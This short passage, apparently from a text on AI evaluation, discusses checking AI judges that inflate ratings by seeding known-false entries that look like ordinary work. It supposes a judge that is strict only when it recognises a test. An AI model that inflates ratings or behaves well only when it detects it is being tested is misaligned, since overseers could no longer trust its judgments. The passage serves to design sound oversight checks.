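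Adding more judges may not help, because if they all inflate ratings, the majority's rating will be inflated too. A better test is for the owner to add entries it knows are false and count how many the judge accepts. These entries have to look like ordinary work, since a judge that recognizes the test may be strict only during the test.
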